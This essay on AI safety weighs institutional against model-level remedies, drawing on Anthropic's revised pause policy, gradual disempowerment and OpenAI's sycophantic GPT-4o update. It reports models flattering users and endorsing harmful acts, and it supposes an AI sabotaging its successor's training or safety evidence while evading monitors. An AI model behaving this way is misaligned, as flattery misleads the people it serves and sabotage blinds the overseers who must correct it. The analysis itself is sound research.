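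Anthropic describes the problem as one of collective action. If a careful company paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME, more bluntly, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

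Competition can weaken the effect of caution without making caution harmful. Suppose three developers each have a third of the market and their models each carry a risk of 3 on some scale. One developer adds safeguards that cut its risk to 1, and the average across all use falls to 2.33. If half its customers then leave for the rivals, the average rises to 2.67. If they all leave, it returns to 3. The average can rise above 3 only if the careful developer was also reducing risk in some other way that is lost with it. If its research had been keeping every rival's risk 10% lower, for example, losing that research would raise the average to 3.33. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how much good its research and influence do, which the company is in a poor position to judge impartially.

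The rewrite partly supports the second premise, because a company that takes safety seriously enough to make such a promise gave it up and named competition as a reason. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was acting on a forecast rather than because a rival had already forced it to abandon a working safeguard.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the announcement. One was that its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Another reason was that the strictest security standard described by the research organisation RAND is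 "currently not possible", and a company would probably need help from national security agencies to meet it. A developer with no competitors would still have both problems. The third reason, a political climate hostile to regulation, does fit the institutional argument.

Other parts of Anthropic's record count against the premise. In May 2025 the company activated the stricter protections against biological weapons mentioned earlier, alone and at what it calls reasonable cost. It promises to maintain or improve these protections whatever others do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's voluntary policy. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish such frameworks.

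The most widely adopted practice, though, was publishing a framework, which burdens a developer far less than stopping work. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain while staying competitive and gave up a promise that could have lost it its position in the industry. This better fits a narrower version of the premise, that competition mainly threatens safety measures that put a developer at a large disadvantage to its rivals.

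One company's policy is still weak evidence about an industry. It also shows only what Anthropic won't promise in advance. A company that hasn't promised to pause may do so anyway when it finds something alarming, and its rivals may too.

### When every model does its job

The third premise would hold even if every developer kept every promise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, argues that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden AI takeover.

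Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that governments and companies need people. A government needs workers to pay taxes, officials to run its offices and soldiers to follow its orders. If a ruler treats all of them badly, they may strike, leave or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

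AI could gradually remove that need. If an AI system does a job more cheaply than a person, a company that keeps the person will have higher costs than competitors that use the AI. Suppose that a hundred firms each replace staff who together earn £1 million a year with an AI service that costs £200,000 a year. Of the £100 million a year that the staff lose, the firms keep £80 million and the company that sells the service receives £20 million. The economy may keep growing while it produces less of what the former staff want, even if every AI model works as intended.

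The effects could then spread and reinforce each other. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to people who no longer pay much tax. The companies can use their wealth to push for laws that make them wealthier. Culture changes too, if AI systems produce much of what people read and provide some of their companionship. People who have lost economic influence would find it harder to defend their political influence, and vice versa. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become permanent, and in the worst case people might be unable to get even what they need to survive.

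Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison. Many of their governments depend little on taxing their citizens, and some treat those citizens badly. But Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil, and it remained one. This gives some support to the institutional argument, since good institutions seem to have survived a change that weakens them elsewhere. It also suggests that citizens don't have to be disempowered when their government stops depending on their taxes.

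Better-aligned models might help as well. An honest assistant could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise. This objection is serious because model-level work could then affect the institutions. Still, a shopkeeper who knows that automation will weaken everyone's position may automate anyway to avoid going bankrupt first, because advice doesn't remove the pressure from competitors.

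Krueger makes the related point that "aligned" leaves open whose wishes a model follows. If everyone woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, he argues, many people would start exploiting flaws in laws and customs that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. If only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, became a million times smarter, power would become extremely concentrated. Models that obey their users resemble the first case, and models that obey their developer resemble the second.

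The weakest part of *Gradual Disempowerment* is the prediction that all this will happen together and continue until people can't reverse it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans are gradually disempowered. People who lose their jobs might vote for limits on AI while their votes still count, or a slump in demand might cut investment in new models. Either would be a balancing loop, and the prediction holds only if such loops are too weak to stop the process.

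The third premise is much weaker than this. It requires only that some harms arise while every model works as intended, and the example of the firms is enough to support it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI systems acquire, and strengthening the ways people take part in decisions. Their proposals include taxing revenue from AI and requiring human oversight of important decisions. They also want research on how to keep whole societies, not just single models, serving human interests. These proposals would change incentives and rules, but nobody has shown they would be strong enough.

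### Is there time?

Institutions often change slowly. Krueger points out that scientists have agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years, with disappointing results. He adds that they do not yet agree about AI safety. Anthropic complains that governments have moved slowly while models have improved rapidly. The European Union has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk uses of AI by 16 months.

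How much this matters depends on whether model-level measures last. Suppose AI causes 100 units of harm a year. A change to the models prevents 40 units in the first year, but competition halves its effect every year after that. New laws prevent nothing for four years and then 30 units a year. After four years, the model change has prevented 75 units and the laws none. The laws overtake it in the seventh year, and by the end of that year they have prevented 90 units and the model change about 79. If the model change didn't erode, it would prevent 40 units every year and the laws would never catch up.

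The second premise is therefore the reason for preferring institutions, and it also determines how long one can wait for them to work. If the harm is a single irreversible catastrophe in year three, laws that start working in year five come too late to prevent it.

People who favour institutional change can reply that some of it is quick. Two of Anthropic's main competitors adopted similar policies within months, without waiting for a legislature. Where change is slow, they can argue that this is a reason to start early, especially with gradual disempowerment, because people who have already lost influence will find it harder to pass laws that protect what remains. Krueger draws the more drastic conclusion that humanity may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time and should begin preparing now. That would give institutions time to catch up, but persuading every major country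 to forgo AI would itself require an enormous institutional change.

### How far back to go

Every cause has earlier causes. Competition pushes a developer to release a model early, investors who want a return add to that competition, and some of those investors are pension funds. Nobody proposes changing the pension system to make chatbots safer, even though it is further upstream. A writer who calls institutions "upstream" therefore has to explain why we should stop tracing causes there, and so does a writer who applies the term to training.

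The labels "upstream" and "downstream" don't help much here. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a version of gradual disempowerment that runs from AI capability, through widespread use and job losses, to people who can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues would use some of the same institutions for the same problem. A tax on AI revenue is upstream of a firm's decision to replace its staff, but any benefits it funds are downstream of the job losses.

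A usable rule for when to stop tracing causes upstream has to refer to what somebody could do. One could stop at the most distant condition that an identifiable body can change before the harm occurs, provided the change would make a difference with everything else left as it is. This fits Ross and Kendler's idea that a cause is something that, if changed, would change the effect. A law requiring outside reviews of all large developers could qualify, because a legislature can enact it and it applies to rivals as well. "Changing the culture of the technology industry" does not qualify until someone says who would change it and how.

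The rule may stop the search at different points for different harms. If a model confuses two drugs, the search could stop at the training data, but if companies hide the results of their safety tests, it would have to go back at least to whoever can make them publish. People can also disagree about what a legislature can realistically do, so those with different political expectations will stop at different points.

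### Rules that work by changing models

Institutions often reduce harm by getting developers to change their models. In the Knight essay's example, the White House got developers to promise to remove nude images from some training data and to test their models for abuse. If fewer abusive images result, the immediate cause is the change in the models, so a defender of model-first safety could fairly ask why the institution should get the credit.

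The two contributions multiply, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them. Suppose that a filter prevents 60% of abuse wherever a developer uses it, and that developers with 30% of the market adopt it voluntarily. If abuse is proportional to market share, the filter prevents 18% of all abuse. A law that extended it to 90% of the market would prevent 54%. Without the law, a better filter that stopped 90% of abuse wherever it was used would prevent 27%.

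| | Filter stops 60% | Filter stops 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with 30% of the market use it | 18% | 27% |
| Developers with 90% of the market use it | 54% | 81% |

In this case the law does more than the better filter. If developers with 90% of the market already used the filter, a law requiring the rest to use it would raise the total only from 54% to 60%, and improving the filter would be the better choice. The argument for institutions is therefore strongest when engineers already have a good safety measure that many developers don't use. When nobody knows how to make a model safe in some respect, a law can fund research, forbid the model or order developers to try, but it can't supply the missing method.

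Some institutional measures can work without changing a model. The payment companies and search engine in the Knight example affect what happens after somebody has made an image. Taxes on AI revenue and limits on the use of AI in government would also leave the models unchanged.

### A dangerous model among good institutions

A single badly behaved model could do great harm even in a well-governed country. Anthropic's policy describes one way this might happen. A company relies heavily on AI systems for its own research, and one of them interferes with its successor's training or with the evidence people use to judge whether that successor is safe. Even if the company had honest managers, outside reviewers and a strict regulator, they might all be relying on false test results.

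Better institutions can make this less likely. They can require a company to keep detailed records, limit what its AI systems may change and let outsiders check the results. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or machines. But the AI searching the logs may share the faults of the AI it monitors, and a regulator who depends on a company's tests can't correct for a deception that nobody has detected. Somebody still has to work out how to train a model that doesn't sabotage its developer, or how to detect sabotage when it happens.

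This objection refutes the claim that changing the pressures always prevents more harm. It leaves open how often a developer would deploy such a model if it had more time, less to gain from being first and a regulator that could block the release. The answer depends partly on whether anyone would notice the problem before release. If tests show a clear danger, the decision depends on incentives and authority, but even a cautious company with no competitors might release the model if it passes every test.

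## Where a change to a model falls on Meadows' list

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had done well in testing, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it made ChatGPT flatter users. The chatbot also agreed with users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, with enough detail to work out where each possible remedy would fall on Meadows' list.

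### A weekend in April

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company fine-tunes a model by reinforcement learning. ("Sycophancy" is the usual word in AI research for excessive flattery and agreement.) OpenAI scores the model's answers on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, so the model's behaviour depends on which signals the company uses and how much each one counts.

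The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed the model's memory of a user and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the score has only two parts, and *s* is the share that comes from user ratings:

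score = (1 − *s*) × main signal + *s* × user rating

A candid answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With *s* at 25%, the candid answer scores higher. Suppose two separate changes each raise *s* by 5 percentage points. Either one alone brings *s* to 30%, and the candid answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. Both together bring it to 35%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.705 to 0.695, a reversal that testing each change separately would miss.

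In OpenAI's tests, the combined model did well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage flattery, but no test in the release process measured it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the model anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

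The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the simpler explanation that the company relied too much on short-term feedback. Neither account compares the same model trained with and without the thumbs signal, and the longer one says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. The explanation is plausible, but it is OpenAI's judgement of its own mistake, made a week afterwards.

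### Do people prefer flattery?

The users in OpenAI's A/B test were not unusual. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The 2026 version, published in *Science* under the same title, adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

They first measured how often 11 models from several developers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum judged that the writer had. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases. When users described harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature,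 the models endorsed 47% of them.

The paper summarises these results as AI affirming users 49% more often than humans did. The figure is best read as percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

Reddit's verdicts are also a debatable standard. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison in a letter to Science, and the reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of criticism from each.

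In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the model either to endorse people's actions or not to.

| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel, live chat |
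|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

(These are differences in average ratings on a seven-point scale between people who got the flattering replies and people who got the critical ones.)

People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the flattering model more, and in the live chat they rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. Neither making the replies warm or machine-like nor telling people that they came from an AI significantly changed how far flattery shifted people's view of the quarrel, although people rated replies lower when they believed an AI had written them. Changing a chatbot's tone or labelling its answers is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

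But Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, without a neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore don't show that people prefer flattery to tactful honesty, which a developer might be able to offer. They also measured only whether people said, after a single session, that they would come back. A person may go back to a blunt adviser once the advice turns out to be right. All the participants were in the United States.

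### One turn of the loop

If people rate flattering answers higher and developers train on those ratings, the next version will flatter more. People may then use it more, which gives the company more ratings, more revenue and a reason to continue. Cheng and colleagues warn of a reinforcing loop like this, and think training for immediate satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. Meng, in a letter quoted in Simanaitis Says (2026), similarly calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product of reinforcement signals".

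Some of these links have better evidence than others. The experiments support the first link, from flattery to higher ratings. OpenAI's account supports the second, from ratings to a more flattering model, but it covers only one update and has no controlled comparison. The evidence that flattery leads to more use comes from what people said they would do. There is some evidence for the link back to the company, because OpenAI released the update after seeing that users liked it.

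No one has followed the whole loop through several rounds, and its strength can't be measured from one. Suppose an update makes a model endorse users 5 percentage points more often. If each later update adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 10 points, but if each adds 1.2 times as much, five updates add 37 points. The first update is the same in both cases. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, so a developer with similar records could look for such a pattern by running the same flattery test on all its old versions.

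In April a balancing loop stopped the process almost at once. OpenAI saw from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended, and went back to the old version. But this loop may work only when the flattery is obvious. According to Stanford (2026), participants could not tell when a model was being overly agreeable, partly because models rarely wrote that the user was "right" and used neutral, academic language. When one user said they had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, the model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Few people would complain about an answer like that, and many would give it a thumbs-up.

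### Ranking six remedies

For now, draw the system boundary around OpenAI, its users and the authorities that could regulate it.

| Remedy | Place on Meadows' list | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the system prompt | 12, numbers | It adjusts the answers and leaves the training as it was |
| Count user ratings for less in the reward | 12, numbers, or 7, gain of a reinforcing loop | It is a setting, but it may control how fast flattery grows |
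| Let a test for flattery block a release | 5, rules | It limits what the company may release |
| Publish the test results | 6, information flows | People outside the company learn something they could not see |
| Impose a legal duty to test | 5, rules | The company can't waive it, and rivals must comply too |
| Measure commercial success differently | 3, goals | It changes what the company is trying to achieve |

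A system prompt is text, so calling it a number is a stretch, and one could also call it a rule for the model. But it works like a tap setting, because it changes what comes out for as long as somebody keeps it there. Still, a quick adjustment can do more good than a deep one when harm is happening every hour. Changing the prompt was the best thing OpenAI could do that Sunday night, because it took effect before the company had begun restoring the old model.

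Reducing the share of user ratings is a clear case of Meadows' main exception. In the invented example, lowering *s* from 35% to 30% reverses which answer the training rewards more, but lowering it from 20% to 15% doesn't change the order. If the reinforcing loop is real, *s* also controls its gain. Nobody has published the evidence needed to decide whether the change belongs in twelfth place or seventh.

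Where a test falls on the list also depends on how its result is used. A test that only produces a report is an information flow, while one that can block a release is a rule. In April the managers knew their testers were uneasy and released the model anyway, which gives a little support to Meadows' ranking of rules above information. OpenAI has promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B results look good. It also plans an optional early trial, which could bring complaints before the launch. But the people who set the pass mark work for the same company as the people who want to launch, and a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

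Publishing the results would help most if readers disliked flattery. Many customers seem to like it, so a company with a high score might not lose much business. Journalists, parents and employers who buy chatbots for their staff have more reason to care. Publication could also make a legal duty easier to enforce.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require an audit of a model's behaviour before release. Such a law would remove a careful company's fear of losing customers to more flattering rivals, at least in the countries where it applied. But if developers knew that the audit used quarrels from Reddit, they could train their models to be stern about those. The auditor would need new questions each time, and would have to check that models had not become needlessly harsh.

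A new measure of success is the hardest remedy to place on Meadows' list. In its first account, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. If that means whether people keep subscribing, the company has found a better way to measure its old goal of growth. It would have a new goal only if it were willing to accept fewer users in return for more honest answers. OpenAI also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, including a choice of defaults. This respects people's differences, but some users would presumably choose a flattering personality.

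### The same reward, two places on the list

If we draw the system's boundary more narrowly, around the training process alone, the reward is the goal, which is third on Meadows' list. Training adjusts billions of weights to raise the score, and nothing inside the process can check whether the score is a good one. This explains how one extra signal could affect answers on everything from business plans to family quarrels.

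If the system's boundary is drawn around the whole company, the reward is a number again. OpenAI's staff chose it because they wanted a product that people would like, and they can choose another. The same is true of the bather's goal of 150 litres. The bather adjusts the tap to reach it, but a parent worried about the water bill sees it as just a number to argue about.

The choice of boundary affects how long one should expect a change to last. Suppose OpenAI removed the thumbs signal but still judged its managers by how much people used ChatGPT. The managers might replace it with a signal based on conversation length, and the flattery could return. Someone who had looked only at the training process would have expected removing the thumbs signal to end the problem. With the boundary around the whole industry, even a change in OpenAI's goal looks smaller, because it is one company's choice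 and customers can go elsewhere.

Some writers want all safety work to use the wider boundary. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on system safety, which covers management and organisational structure as well as machines. On this view, the meeting where OpenAI decided to launch is as much part of the system as the reward. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) cites Meadows for the idea of finding leverage points by mapping actors, incentives and feedback loops, and shifts attention from single models to how organisations make decisions.

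However, the wider boundary leaves out details that were needed for the repair. An investigator who studied only OpenAI's incentives could have predicted that it might release a flattering model, but not that three apparently harmless changes would combine to produce one in April.

The system can reasonably include whoever could undo the change during the period one cares about. For the weekend of the rollback, that meant the engineers and the model. For the following year it includes the managers who choose the reward, and for the next decade, competitors, investors and legislators. Someone who calls the reward a goal and someone who calls it a number may therefore agree on the facts but be planning for different lengths of time.

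### When the model helps to set the goals

So far, people have set the goals and the model has been the result. That could change if a company gave a model enough autonomy. For example, a developer's model might summarise customer feedback, propose how much each reward signal should count, write the release tests and draft the targets that the directors approve. A change to that model could change the company's goals, and would then belong near the top of the list even if the system being analysed were the whole company. The change might also count as self-organisation, since the model would be helping to redesign the process that produces its successor.

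This could go wrong even if the model had no secret plan. Suppose a director asks it whether launching a month early is reasonable, and it praises something about the idea. Cheng and colleagues' participants became surer of themselves after such replies, and often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". Their experiments were about personal quarrels, so it is a guess that executives would react the same way to product advice. But it is easy to imagine a meeting where every director has already consulted the same agreeable model.

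A much weaker version happened in April, when the model's answers won over the users whose reactions decided its release. Any measurement that managers rely on, including a sales chart, can influence a company's goals in this way. An autonomous model would produce more of these measurements, and they would be harder to check independently.

AI systems might also be able to influence outside rules. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat AI as one of the actors in society and warn that measures meant to strengthen the state could let companies or AI systems capture the regulatory process. They conclude that no single lever will rebalance power, so policymakers need several at once, with continuous feedback on whether the system is adapting around them. If the regulator uses the same model to read the company's reports, an analyst should put the regulator inside the boundary as well.

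Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting AI's autonomy in some areas and restricting its ownership of assets and participation in markets, measures Meadows would call rules. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because they give up some of AI's potential value and depend on international cooperation under growing pressure. A company could take a smaller step by having people set the reward and the pass marks without the model's help. This would be slower, and it would last only as long as the company thought the delay was worth it.

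### Other attempts to apply the list to AI

The fullest attempt to apply Meadows' list to AI is *Five Ps* (Nabavi and Browne, 2022), which became a journal article, *Leverage zones in Responsible AI* (2023). *Five Ps* condenses the twelve places on the list into four zones, which make up the five Ps together with the problem itself. Its main example is a social media company whose product spreads misinformation and extremism.

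| Zone | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Adjust its algorithms and build tools to find bias |
| Process | Recruit more varied development teams, issue guidelines and offer training |
| Pathway | Set up ethics boards and give staff new responsibilities |
| Purpose | Aim for truth-seeking or social cohesion instead of engagement |

Some of these placements are doubtful. Professional guidelines are rules, which should put them under Pathway. Ethics boards belong at different places on Meadows' original list depending on whether they can only give advice, which is a form of information, or can stop a product, which is a form of power over it. Nabavi and Browne do point out that a model's misclassification can be framed as a Parameter problem to fix in the algorithm or as a Purpose problem that calls the whole project into question. The reward in GPT-4o's training has the same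 ambiguity.

They also argue that if a company cares only about maximising engagement, adjusting its algorithms will have no direct effect on the spread of misinformation. The GPT-4o case suggests that this is too strong. OpenAI removed an unusually flattering model in about a day without changing its business model. The business model matters more for whether the problem comes back.

Nabavi and Browne say that most work on responsible AI stays in the lower zones, but they don't count the initiatives the way Dorninger and colleagues did for food and energy. They also don't compare the results of intervening in different zones. They acknowledge that the idea is at an early stage in this field and that researchers still need ways to identify and validate the zones.

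Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* sorts four barriers from the research literature into the same zones: a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the division of work into modules along a supply chain, and organisational culture. The barriers fell in all four zones and did not match the zones that current approaches address. This classification could help a company notice that it is training people who already know what is wrong but have no authority to fix it. It doesn't measure what happens when somebody removes a barrier.

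Other papers borrow less from Meadows. *Decoding the Black Box* (Tallam, 2025) names three leverage points for governing AI: transparent data practices, the involvement of varied groups, and regular audits. It doesn't rank them, and it presents them as ways to get significant improvements with minimal disruption, whereas Meadows thought a system would resist changes at high leverage points. *On Analyzing Self-Driving Networks* (2018) applies her ideas to computer networks that manage themselves. Its summary of her ranking treats shorter delays as part of better information flows, although she ranks delays ninth and information flows sixth.

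*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) has more data than any of these, but the data are about why engineering students drop out of the National University of Tucumán in Argentina. Students had to pass some courses in order, in chains of up to fourteen, so one early failure could delay every course after it. Students who fell behind could also lose their full enrolment rights, and Paz estimates that this rule caused more dropout than their poor results alone would explain. In a computer simulation, better teaching and more generous deadlines had modest effects on their own, but much larger ones once the university shortened the chains.

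This result suggests that the value of one intervention can depend on another, which matters for ranking them. Giving user ratings less weight, for example, might do little to reduce flattery until managers stop rewarding engagement. But Paz cites Meadows for general ideas about complex systems and does not use her ranking, and the students in the study were simulated.

Paz argues that the lessons transfer to AI because universities and the AI industry are both complex systems with feedback, adaptation and effects out of proportion to their causes. Rainforests have those properties too, so a regulator can't work out which rule to write from those properties alone. Nobody has implemented Paz's proposed framework for governing AI. Paz acknowledges this, as well as relying on a single university and having a personal stake in both frameworks.

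One of Paz's principles, judging a decision only by what people could have known at the time, is still useful in the GPT-4o case. In April, OpenAI had good scores, contented users and a few experts who couldn't quite say what bothered them, so the need for a flattery test was less obvious than it is now. The next problem may be one that nobody has written a test for, which is a reason to let such experts delay a release.

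None of these works tests Meadows' order on AI. A developer could test the order of remedies near the bottom of the list by training copies of one model with different weights on user ratings, giving some copies a stricter system prompt, and measuring how much each copy flatters users. To compare these remedies with a legal duty or a new commercial goal, researchers would need several companies or countries that made such changes at different times, and a measure of flattery that every developer had agreed to report.
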